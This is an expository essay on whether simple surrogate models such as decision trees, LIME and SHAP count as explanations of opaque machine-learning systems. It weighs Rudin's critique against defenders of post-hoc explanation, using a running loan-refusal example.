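# Whether a simple surrogate model explains an AI system, or still has to be explained to its audience

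## Opaque models, surrogate models and how a surrogate is made

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated or secret one. The original model, f, still makes the predictions, and people read the surrogate, g, to find out how f behaves. A typical surrogate is a short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an answer, or a formula that adds up a handful of weighted factors. Computer scientists have built surrogates since at least the mid-1990s, and in many papers they treat a close enough imitation as an explanation of the original. Critics reply that a readable imitation is only material for an explanation, which someone still has to give.

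### Why some models are opaque

The simplest reason a model is opaque is that its maker keeps it secret. US courts use a tool called COMPAS in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, and its maker treats the formula as commercial property. In medicine, according to Liu and Yang (2026) in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, a hospital can often use a commercial model only through an interface that takes a patient's data and returns a numerical prediction.

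Other models can be inspected but are too large to understand. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and although anyone can follow one small tree, nobody can keep a thousand in mind at once. Deep neural networks are even harder to follow because each layer does arithmetic on the results of the layer before. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for both proprietary models and models that people can't understand. COMPAS may well be both, since its calculation uses more than 130 factors.

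A model can also be short and public but still incomprehensible because its inputs are. Programs that classify text often first turn each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A reader learns nothing from seeing a large weight on the forty-seventh of those numbers. Publishing a model's formula removes the secrecy, but does little to help readers understand a model that is very large or has unreadable inputs.

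### What a surrogate is for

Many opaque systems run without anyone asking for reasons. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers can state the problem precisely and no explanation is needed if the planes stay apart. But a loan applicant who is turned down will want a detailed explanation, even though one who is approved probably never will.

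Developers use surrogates to catch faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a program that sorts newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts they held back for testing. A surrogate fitted around a single post showed that its decision relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The program had picked up a quirk of the data set that the test score did not reveal.

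Engineers also use the term "surrogate model" for a fast statistical model that stands in for a slow simulation. Simulating the air flow over a wing can take hours or days, so they train a surrogate on a limited number of runs and use it to try out thousands of wing shapes. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, distinguish this kind of surrogate, also called an emulator, from the "simplified interpretable proxy" of explainable machine learning. An emulator has to be fast to run but need not be readable. Many emulators are neural networks or large forests, so an engineer who wants to understand one needs a further method to explain it. Speed matters less for the surrogates in the debate about explanation, because f may already be fast and g exists so that someone can read it.

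### Fitting a global surrogate

A global surrogate is meant to imitate f on every input that f might receive. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the original model the "teacher" and notes that the surrogate can belong to a quite different family of models, as when a decision tree imitates a neural network. The procedure requires only the ability to give the teacher inputs and see its outputs, not access to its internals.

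Suppose a bank uses an opaque model to approve or refuse loans. An analyst can query the model but cannot inspect its inner workings, and wants a small decision tree that behaves the same way.

The analyst begins by collecting inputs. Past applications are the obvious source and may be enough, but a tree splits its data repeatedly, so the questions near the bottom are based on very few cases. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* addressed this with an algorithm called TREPAN. Because the original network could be queried on any input, TREPAN generated new cases whenever it ran short, and it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question in the tree. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate new cases. They estimate the distribution of the real data,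 then sample cases from it that satisfy every condition on the path to the branch they are about to split.

Next the analyst runs every case through f and records the output. The surrogate g learns from these outputs, not from the true outcomes. In the bank's case, an old application that f refuses is labelled "refused", whatever the borrower went on to do. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) supports this choice because it finds that training on the original model's predicted labels can bring the surrogate's behaviour substantially closer to the original's than training on the real ones. The analyst also has to choose how much of the output to keep. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that if the analyst records only the decision, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a plain "yes", so g cannot learn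 that the first case was borderline.

Then comes the training itself. The analyst picks a family G of models simple enough to read, say trees with no more than three leaves (a leaf is an end point, where the tree gives its answer), and looks for the member of G that disagrees least with f. In the notation of Burkart and Huber, slightly adapted, the chosen surrogate is

g* = argmin over g in G of (1/n) Σ S(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))

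where x₁ to xₙ are the collected inputs, S is a penalty for each disagreement, and "argmin" means "the g that makes this average smallest". Searching every possible tree is usually too slow, so most algorithms build one question at a time. They try out the candidate questions and keep the one that leaves f's answers most uniform within each of the two resulting groups. TREPAN also has a rule for where to grow next. It multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the rate at which the tree and the network disagree there. A branch that receives 30% of cases and gets 20% of them wrong scores 0.06, and so it grows before a branch that receives 5% and gets 40% wrong, which scores 0.02. Growth stops at a size limit. Craven and Shavlik set theirs at 15 questions.

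Last, the analyst measures fidelity, which is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs match the original model's. The test uses held-out inputs, meaning cases that played no part in the training, because a tree can memorise the cases it has seen. For yes-or-no decisions fidelity is a simple proportion:

fidelity = (number of held-out cases where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of held-out cases)

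For outputs that are numbers, analysts use the average squared difference instead, or R², a measure on which 1 is a perfect match.

Fidelity, a surrogate's agreement with the original model, is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with what is true in the world. Craven and Shavlik reported both for decision trees extracted from neural networks. On heart disease data, the network was right in 84.5% of test cases and the tree in 81.8%, while the two agreed in 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was right slightly more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). Across their four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. A surrogate can also have high fidelity to a mediocre model. Bastani and colleagues trained a forest on prostate cancer data that scored 0.749 against the real diagnoses (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect), and their tree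 scored 0.900 against the forest. A surrogate with high fidelity copies the original's mistakes too, as it should if it is to explain how the original behaves.

The bank's analyst ends up with this tree:

1. If debts exceed 40% of income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is under €2,500 a month, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The analyst checks the tree against 1,000 held-out applications that the original model has already decided. The tree and the model agree on 930 of them, a fidelity of 93%. In the other 70, the tree approves someone the model refused or refuses someone the model approved, and the analyst can't tell from the percentage alone who those applicants are.

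Three rules are easy to take in, but a real surrogate may need many more. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, write surrogates for 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke, which it could only query. Its formulas reached an average R² of 0.976 on held-out patients, against 0.959 for a conventional surrogate that the researchers fitted themselves. But the conventional surrogate had 42 terms, while the typical formula from GPT-6 Astra had 128. These formulas imitate the models impressively well, but one that long would be an odd explanation to give a patient.

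### Fitting a local surrogate

Ana is one of the refused applicants. She earns €3,000 a month, her debts equal 45% of her income, and she has missed two payments. The tree's first question leads to a refusal, which matches the original model's decision, but none of the tree's questions are about missed payments.

Ana may not care how the bank treats everyone else. A local surrogate imitates f only for inputs near one case. A curved and complicated boundary between "approve" and "refuse" can be almost straight within a small region, so a very simple g may follow it well there. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, add that a smaller region reduces the surrogate's coverage, so it is useful for fewer cases.

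They also set out a recipe that many local methods share. In Ana's case, the analyst generates a neighbourhood of made-up applicants who resemble her, one with debts at 43%, another with an income of €2,900, another with a single missed payment. The analyst runs f on each of them, gives more weight to those most like Ana, and fits a simple model to the weighted results. If that model is a weighted sum, it produces a short list showing how strongly debts, income and missed payments each push towards refusal for people in roughly her position. The analyst needs to take some care in generating the applicants, because random changes can create impossible ones, such as an applicant with a negative income.

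The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still describes it as widely adopted ten years on. LIME picks its surrogate by solving

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the case in question, here Ana's application, and ξ(x) is the surrogate that LIME returns for it.
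- f is the original model, and f(x) is typically the probability it gives to one answer, such as "refuse".
- G is the family of readable models that the analyst allows, and g is any one of them.
- πₓ is a measure of closeness to x. It gives each made-up case z a weight, high if z resembles x and low if it does not.
- L(f, g, πₓ) is the total disagreement between f and g over the made-up cases, with each case counted according to its weight. A large L means an unfaithful surrogate.
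- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of factors in a weighted sum.

LIME therefore selects the surrogate g with the smallest sum of local disagreement, L, and complexity, Ω. Minimizing L alone could produce a formula with hundreds of terms, while minimizing Ω alone could produce a single constant, which is readable but useless as an explanation.

In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, g is a weighted sum and the disagreement is

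L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). Here D is the distance between the made-up case and the real one, and σ is a width that the analyst sets. A case half a width away from Ana gets a weight of about 0.78, and a case two widths away gets about 0.02, so an error on the near one costs roughly forty times as much. The choice of weighting matters a good deal. When Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, compared LIME's weights with a set derived from game theory, some of the estimated effects in one test reversed direction.

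LIME keeps two descriptions of every case because people may not be able to read the original model's inputs. The original model receives z in whatever form it needs, embeddings included, while the surrogate receives only z′, a list of ones and zeros recording which understandable pieces are present. For a text, the pieces are words, and LIME makes up new cases by deleting some of them at random. For an image, they are patches of similar pixels, which it greys out. Ribeiro and colleagues define Ω so that any g using more than K words gets an infinite penalty. An exact search under that rule is impractical, so LIME first selects K promising words with a standard statistical method and then works out their weights. With 5,000 made-up cases, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to produce an explanation for a forest of 1,000 trees. For a large image-recognition network, it took about ten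 minutes.

Later researchers have changed most parts of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists variants that sample the neighbourhood more carefully and others, including LIME-SUP and LORE, that fit a tree instead of a weighted sum. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) extends the method to language models by altering the prompt, measuring how much the generated text changes, and fitting a surrogate to those changes.

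### Ana and the tree

Ribeiro and colleagues "define an explanation as a model" drawn from G. They also say that what people can interpret depends on who they are. A specialist may be able to interpret a small network of probabilities, while a layperson may prefer a few weighted factors. Under the formal definition, the bank's tree is an explanation as soon as the computer produces it, before anyone has looked at it.

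Suppose the bank prints the tree and posts it to Ana. She can see that debts above 40% of income lead to refusal and that hers are at 45%. If she paid them down to 39%, the tree would approve her. She cannot tell from the tree whether the original model would do the same, or whether her two missed payments counted against her. A bank inspector with the same printout might want to know something else, such as what happened in the 70 cases where the tree and the model give different results. Does giving the tree to Ana, or to anyone else, count as giving them an explanation?

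## The view that a simple model is its own explanation

Many computer scientists would say that the tree explains the bank's model because it is short enough to read and nearly always gives the same answer as the model. On this view, Ana already has the explanation, even if she has further questions.

### From rule extraction to "explanation models"

The view grew out of research in the 1990s on extracting readable rules from neural networks. Craven's thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), defined the task as producing a comprehensible description of what a trained network has learned, given the network and its training data. The description also had to closely approximate the network's predictions. The thesis's main solution was TREPAN.

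Craven argues that a readable tree trained to imitate a good network can be more accurate than one trained on the original data, because networks predict better on some problems and the tree can keep part of that advantage. On Craven and Shavlik's heart disease data, TREPAN's tree was right in 81.8% of cases, compared with 71.0% for a tree that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the patient records.

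Craven wanted descriptions that experts in the relevant field could understand, but Craven and Shavlik did not ask any experts. They considered comprehensibility too hard to measure directly, so they counted the questions in each tree and the symbols in those questions. On one set of DNA data, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions and C4.5's averaged 155. On the heart disease data, TREPAN's trees had fewer questions than C4.5's (11.8 against 17.5) but more symbols (20.8 against 17.5), because a single TREPAN question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?" The two counts therefore rank the heart disease trees differently, and neither measures how easily a cardiologist could follow them.

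The best-known statement of the view came two decades later, in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017): "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Their reason is that a simple model represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. A deep network also represents itself perfectly but is not easy to understand, so people need a simpler "explanation model", which Lundberg and Lee define as any interpretable approximation of the original model. They treat every explanation of a prediction as such a model, even a short list of factors with a number beside each.

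Their own method, SHAP, produces such a list. It explains one prediction with the formula

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₘz′ₘ

where φ₀ is the original model's average output, each z′ marks a factor as present or absent, as in LIME, and each φ is the amount that the factor adds or takes away.

Suppose the bank's model gives the average applicant a 30% probability of refusal and gives Ana 80%, and that only her debts and her missed payments make a difference. Given only her debts, the model's output would be 40% on average. Given only her missed payments, it would be 50%. Adding debts first raises the figure by 10 points, and adding them second raises it by 30 (from 50% to 80%), so SHAP takes the average and assigns 20 points to debts. The same calculation assigns 30 points to missed payments. The 30% baseline plus these 20 and 30 points equals Ana's 80%.

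Lundberg and Lee proved that this way of dividing the credit is the only one of its form with three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's output, an absent factor must get zero, and a factor's number must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes more. They also reported user studies in which SHAP values matched people's intuitions better than some rival methods did, but the proof does not involve people.

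### The inference and what speaks for it

The claim has since spread into applied work. Welsch and Kowalczyk (2023), in *Designing Explainable Predictive Machine Learning Artifacts*, a guide for researchers who build business tools, break it into two conditions. A simple model can explain how inputs go with outputs because it represents those associations and because it is easy to understand. An opaque model meets only the first condition. A surrogate is meant to meet the second fully and the first well enough, which gives an argument in four steps:

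1. A person can read a simple model from start to finish.
2. Reading it shows how its outputs arise from its inputs.
3. A good surrogate is simple, and its outputs nearly always match the original model's.
4. So reading the surrogate shows, for nearly all cases, how the original model's outputs arise.

One attraction of this view is that people can use a single model to answer many questions. Anyone with a copy of the bank's tree can work out what it predicts for someone whose income has dropped to €2,400, without asking the bank. A letter that gives the reason for one refusal can't be used this way. Craven listed this as one reason for wanting comprehensible models, since people can use them to explain particular cases as they come up.

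Researchers can also score a surrogate without recruiting participants. A computer can measure the surrogate's size and fidelity, so two laboratories can test rival methods on the same data and agree on which did better. Experiments with human readers are slow, and their results depend on who takes part.

A surrogate is also easier to check than a written explanation. If a bank employee writes Ana a paragraph about why she was refused, it may be tactful, self-serving or mistaken, and she has no easy way to find out. Language models' descriptions of their own reasoning have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites several studies in which these descriptions were often unfaithful to the computation, since many plausible explanations fit the same behaviour. The bank's tree makes a definite prediction for every applicant, so an inspector who can query the original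 model can find cases where the two disagree. But the bank still chooses which tree to print, and that choice matters more than holders of this view tend to admit.

### Rudin's objection to surrogates

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, accepts the first two steps of the argument and rejects the rest. She writes that inherently interpretable models "provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the model computes. She thinks surrogates should not be called explanations.

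One of Rudin's arguments is that a surrogate people still need alongside the original model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, the bank could decide applications with the surrogate alone. If the surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. People who can't tell which tenth can't trust any of them, and so, she argues, they can't trust the original model either.

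This seems too hasty when someone can query the original model. The bank's analyst can run Ana's application through both models and see that they agree. A perfect copy would also be useful to people who can't replace the original, such as an inspector or a hospital that rents its model. But two models can agree about Ana for different reasons, and Rudin's objection on this point is much harder to answer.

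Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret tool that courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that the formula gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that both factors are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate could therefore predict that people will be arrested "because they are black" and match COMPAS's outputs well, even if COMPAS never received anyone's race as an input. She argues that ProPublica's formula could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, but she does not claim to know that it ignores race. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) still describes its dependence on race as unclear.

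The bank's tree, which refuses Ana because of her debts, may have the same fault. If people with heavy debts usually miss payments too, the original model might refuse them mainly for the missed payments, and the tree would still match its decisions in 93% of cases. Ana could then spend a year paying down her debts and still be refused.

Rudin suggests calling these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports a harsher view, which it argues against. Some critics call explanations added after training "fool's gold" because they see them as rationalisations that discourage users from thinking critically about the system.

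In practice, adding a surrogate also gives engineers a second model to troubleshoot, and when an explanation looks odd, either model may be at fault. A surrogate can also make a needlessly complicated system look acceptable. COMPAS, for example, uses many factors that people type in from a questionnaire. Rudin calculates that if they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error (about 73% if the errors are independent). A model with five inputs would largely avoid this problem, which a surrogate cannot fix.

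Rudin would have courts and banks make decisions with the simple model itself. To predict rearrest, she offers a list of rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

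Rudin's credit example is closer to Ana's case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that the interpretable models performed no differently from the explained black boxes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never even try to build an interpretable model.

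Rudin also has a theory of why accurate simple models should be common. When data are limited, many different models usually predict about equally well, and statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. An analyst who trains a simple model directly on the data can choose any member of the set, whereas one who fits a surrogate has to approximate a particular complicated function and usually loses accuracy in doing so.

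Finding that member can take a lot of computation, because ordinary tree-building algorithms never go back to correct a poor early question. On a standard test problem presented by Rudin and colleagues, the usual method produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right in 69% of test cases. A newer algorithm that searches for the best possible trade-off between size and accuracy found a tree with 9 leaves that was right in 73%.

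Ana can get a short explanation even from a long model. Rudin describes a lender's model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". An applicant who meets that ground needs to see only that one, since it is enough for a refusal whatever else is in her record. It is the model's real reason, which Ana can't be sure of getting from the tree.

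### What defenders of surrogates reply

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues that simple models are "inherently crippled by the need to be understandable". People can take in only so much, and the paper says it is unlikely that anyone could build a model that judges accurately whether a sentence is positive or negative and is small enough to understand. If a surrogate provides the explanation, the original model can be as complicated as the task requires. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on images, sound and text, but say researchers can make the networks themselves interpretable. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It is about as accurate as the opaque network it is based on.

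*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared models on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black box scored 0.917, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each factor scored 0.900, and a predictor built only from the black box's SHAP explanations scored 0.895. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. It also acknowledges that a predictor built from unfaithful explanations could score well for the wrong reasons, the same problem that arose with COMPAS. Someone who shares Rudin's priorities might gladly give up 0.017 of AUC for a model that needs no surrogate.

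The reply I find no good answer to in Rudin's work is a more mundane one.

Many opaque systems are already in use or belong to someone else. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can retrofit such a system with an inherently interpretable design, so it can only be explained after the fact. Rudin's advice is useful to a bank that is choosing a model, but Ana's bank has already used one to refuse her.

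*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that doctors and other experts also explain their judgements after the fact, and not always accurately. Few people conclude that experts should stop explaining and follow fixed if-then rules. The paper recommends testing surrogates and other after-the-fact accounts and stating their limits.

Marques-Silva (2022) argues in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that even "interpretable" models need explaining, whereas both camps assume that a simple model explains itself. For example, the bank's tree refuses an applicant who earns €2,000 a month and has debts at 30% of income. The path to the refusal contains two conditions, that debts are not above 40% and that income is under €2,500. The first is irrelevant, because the tree refuses everyone who earns under €2,500. A careful reader can spot this in a tree with three leaves, but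 in larger trees the number of irrelevant conditions can grow without limit, so Marques-Silva uses automated logic to remove them.

### Explanation as a surrogate fitted for a task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states the surrogate view in its most general form, starting from the problem of rival explanations. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions.

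The paper reports similar false discoveries in AI. In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using only the internal activity of BERT, a language model. The probes beat random guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Those probes did well enough that the results from the real BERT were not statistically significantly better at any layer. A successful probe was therefore poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment.

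The proposed remedy is to state exactly what an explanation is for. Every explanation becomes a surrogate fitted for a task, and a task has three parts:

- μ is a distribution of queries, meaning the questions that the surrogate should answer and how much each one counts. A query may ask what f does with an ordinary input, or what it would do if someone changed an input or forced an internal part to take a certain value.
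- G is, as before, the class of admissible surrogates. (The paper writes it as ℰ.)
- D is an error measure, which gives the size of the mistake when the surrogate's answer differs from the true one.

The score of a surrogate g is its average error over the queries:

L(g) = E over q drawn from μ of [ D(q(f), q(g)) ]

Here q(f) is the true answer to the query, q(g) is the surrogate's answer, and E is the average. The best explanation for the task is the g in G with the lowest score. If that score is high, no surrogate in G can answer the queries well, and the analyst needs a different kind of surrogate.

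For the bank's tree, μ gives equal weight to the 1,000 held-out applications, and D is 0 when the tree and the model agree and 1 when they don't. The tree's score is then 0.07, which is 1 minus its 93% fidelity.

A problem arises when several surrogates tie for the lowest score. The paper calls such a task non-identifiable and illustrates it with a tiny system. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. There are three possible explanations: A produces the output, B does, or both do. Switching off B to test the first explanation leaves the output equal to X, and so does switching off A to test the second. All three explanations therefore have an error of zero. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both", but it doesn't settle whether to pick A or B, since the two are interchangeable.

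Further queries break the tie. When A is forced to 1 while X is 0, the real system outputs 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters, leaving the explanation that both matter. If at least one surrogate can answer every query perfectly, adding queries can reduce the number of ties but never increase it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which queries will break the ties. According to the paper, researchers should report all the tied explanations, instead of picking one, until someone finds those queries.

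This makes Rudin's objection more precise. If nearly everyone in the bank's records with heavy debts has also missed payments, a tree that asks about debts and a tree that asks about missed payments will score almost the same. The analyst can find out which tree better matches the model by querying the model about invented applicants who have heavy debts and a perfect payment record. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's answer is unique among weighted sums with three chosen properties, but those restrictions are assumptions about what an explanation should look like. The bank's tree is not a weighted sum, and it leaves out the missed payments, to which SHAP gave the most credit.

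The audience does have some influence through the choice of μ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that no single explanation of a network is the correct one, because the right description depends on what people want to use it for. Once someone has fixed the task, there is a fact of the matter about which surrogates are best.

Suppose Ana asks whether the model would approve her if she cut her debts to 39% of income, if she had missed no payments, and if both were true. Say the model's answers are no, yes and yes, and the tree's are yes, no and yes. The tree is wrong on two of the three, so its error is 0.67 on Ana's questions, compared with 0.07 on the bank's queries.

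The framework doesn't require the bank to use Ana's questions. The paper acknowledges that researchers can choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, and asks only that they disclose the choice. The audience can also influence G, since the paper recommends surrogates with few enough parts for people to simulate in their heads. But D always compares the surrogate's answers with the original model's, not with a reader's understanding of them, and the paper explicitly excludes studies of what people understand from its framework. A tree that answered all three of Ana's questions correctly would get a perfect score even if the bank printed it in a language she can't read.

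## The view that a simple model still has to be explained

Other researchers think no such score is enough, because an explanation has to make somebody understand something. In their view, someone who sends Ana the tree still has to explain the refusal to her.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that a simple surrogate still has to be explained. They compare surrogates with scientific models, which people can rely on only if they know where the models hold and where they fail. They also say that people who ask why something happened want an answer that explains why it happened instead of a particular alternative, picks out one or two causes and suits the person asking. Someone who receives only the surrogate gets neither its limits nor an answer of this kind. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that a surrogate is a "do it yourself kit" for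 explanations. They think trained people can use the kit, but doubt that most people affected by a decision can.

### Surrogates as scientific models

Newton's laws of motion break down at very large and very small scales, but schools still teach them and engineers use them for most everyday work. GPS is an exception, because it would be too inaccurate if its designers ignored general relativity. Mittelstadt and colleagues think surrogates are models of this sort. The bank's tree is a rough description of the original model, reliable for some applicants and possibly quite wrong about others.

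They borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse to describe what a user needs to know about such a model. A positive analogy is a known similarity between the model and the thing it represents, a negative analogy is a known difference, and a neutral analogy is a respect in which nobody yet knows whether the two are alike. The terms go back to Keynes in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).

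The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* gives the example of a wooden scale model of an aeroplane. The length of its wings relative to its tail is a positive analogy, because the real plane has the same proportions. The wood is a negative analogy. Neutral analogies are the ones worth investigating, and they may prove positive or negative. Bohr's model of the atom succeeded for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

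The bank's analyst can sort the properties of the tree in the same way. The tree and the original model give the same decision on 930 of the held-out applications, which is a positive analogy, and differ on the other 70, which is a negative one. The neutral analogies include whether the original model has any threshold at 40% of income and whether it would approve Ana if she cut her debts to 39%. A fidelity of 93% doesn't settle either question. The analyst can settle the second by querying the model, but Ana can't.

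Mittelstadt and colleagues say that a surrogate is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to someone who doesn't understand its limits. They also complained in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing where their approximations held. A fidelity score alone doesn't show where an approximation holds.

### The bee, the fly and the spider

Some of a surrogate's limits come from its form. Mittelstadt and colleagues show this for weighted sums, the surrogates LIME usually produces, using an example adapted from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

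Suppose a man believes that a creature is a bee because someone told him it has six legs and four wings. If he hears that it has three wings instead, he will probably decide that it is a bee that lost one. If he hears that it has two, he may decide that it is a fly. He will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings.

A weighted sum can't represent the first part of this, because it gives each wing the same weight, while how much a wing matters depends on how many have already gone. Say the man is 95% sure of "bee" at four wings, 93% sure at three and 10% sure at two. A straight line that matches his confidence at four wings and two gives 52.5% at three, which is about 40 points too low. A line that matches it at four and three gives 91% at two, which is 81 points too high.

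The spider raises a different problem because legs and wings matter only in combination. If an analyst starts from the bee and changes one feature at a time, neither change produces a spider, so both features get a weight of zero. If the analyst averages over the possible orders of the changes, as SHAP does, each feature gets half the credit. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask whether the man's belief depends wholly on legs, wholly on wings or weakly on both, and a weighted sum gives no good answer.

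Loans present a similar difficulty. To measure how much Ana's income contributed to her refusal, the analyst has to compare it with some other income, because the bank's model can't process an application that leaves income blank. Her €3,000 may look like a point in her favour when compared with €2,000 and like the reason for the refusal when compared with €10,000. Ana would need to know which income the analyst had compared hers with to make sense of the result.

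Decision trees handle the bee example better because they can check whether the creature has at least three wings, and can check the legs before the wings. The example is therefore strong evidence against reading too much into a list of weights, but weaker evidence against the bank's tree, whose main weakness is that it may use the wrong factors.

### How people explain things to one another

The rest of the argument depends on Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly to find out what AI researchers had been missing. He focuses on everyday explanations of particular events and finds that they share several features. Mittelstadt and colleagues take up three of these: everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

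People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action equally well. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the history of the foil. To explain why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, it is enough to mention the spider's eight legs, without discussing eyes, wings or a stinger.

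Ana might want to know why the bank refused her loan instead of approving it, and the tree can answer that. But suppose her sister has the same income and debts, has never missed a payment, and got a loan from the same bank last week. Ana now wants to know why the bank approved her sister and refused her. The tree predicts a refusal for both, so it can't explain why the bank treated them differently.

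Explanations are selective because complete ones would be unmanageable. Miller describes a story of a few paragraphs, used in psychology experiments, about a fatal car accident. A chart of everything that led to the accident has more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people asked to explain it mention only a few and tend to choose the abnormal ones. Faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere were both necessary for the Challenger shuttle's explosion in 1986, but the seals are a better explanation because there is oxygen at every launch.

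The choice also depends on who is listening. In one experiment, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed the partner already knew about George's character, and others believed the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Both groups chose causes they thought would be new to the partner. Miller quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who describes explaining as involving three elements: "Someone explains something to someone."

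Listeners expect this kind of selection, so irrelevant details can mislead them. Psychologists asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the student, people made less extreme predictions in both cases. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. People had apparently assumed that they were told each fact for a reason. Ana might make the same assumption about the tree's question on income and conclude that her €3,000 counted against her.

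Miller also finds that statistics make poor explanations on their own. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class did too. The bank's tree is somewhat similar. It shows that the model refuses nearly everyone with debts above 40% of income, and Ana could reasonably ask why.

Miller concludes that displaying the causes of a decision is not the same as explaining it. A person may still be able to work out an explanation from the display.

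### The kit and a possible substitute

This is why Mittelstadt and colleagues call a surrogate a kit for producing explanations. A developer can use one to answer "what if" questions or to look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues think it makes more sense to give most people the finished answer.

The same three researchers had already proposed a way to produce such answers, called counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in a case for the output to differ. Their method finds one by solving

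c* = argmin over c, max over λ, of [ λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x) ]

Here x is Ana's real application, c is an altered version of it, T is the output she wanted, and d is the size of the alteration. The weight λ penalizes any gap between f(c) and T, so the search finds the smallest change that produces the desired output. The computer queries the original model rather than a surrogate, so the result is true of that model.

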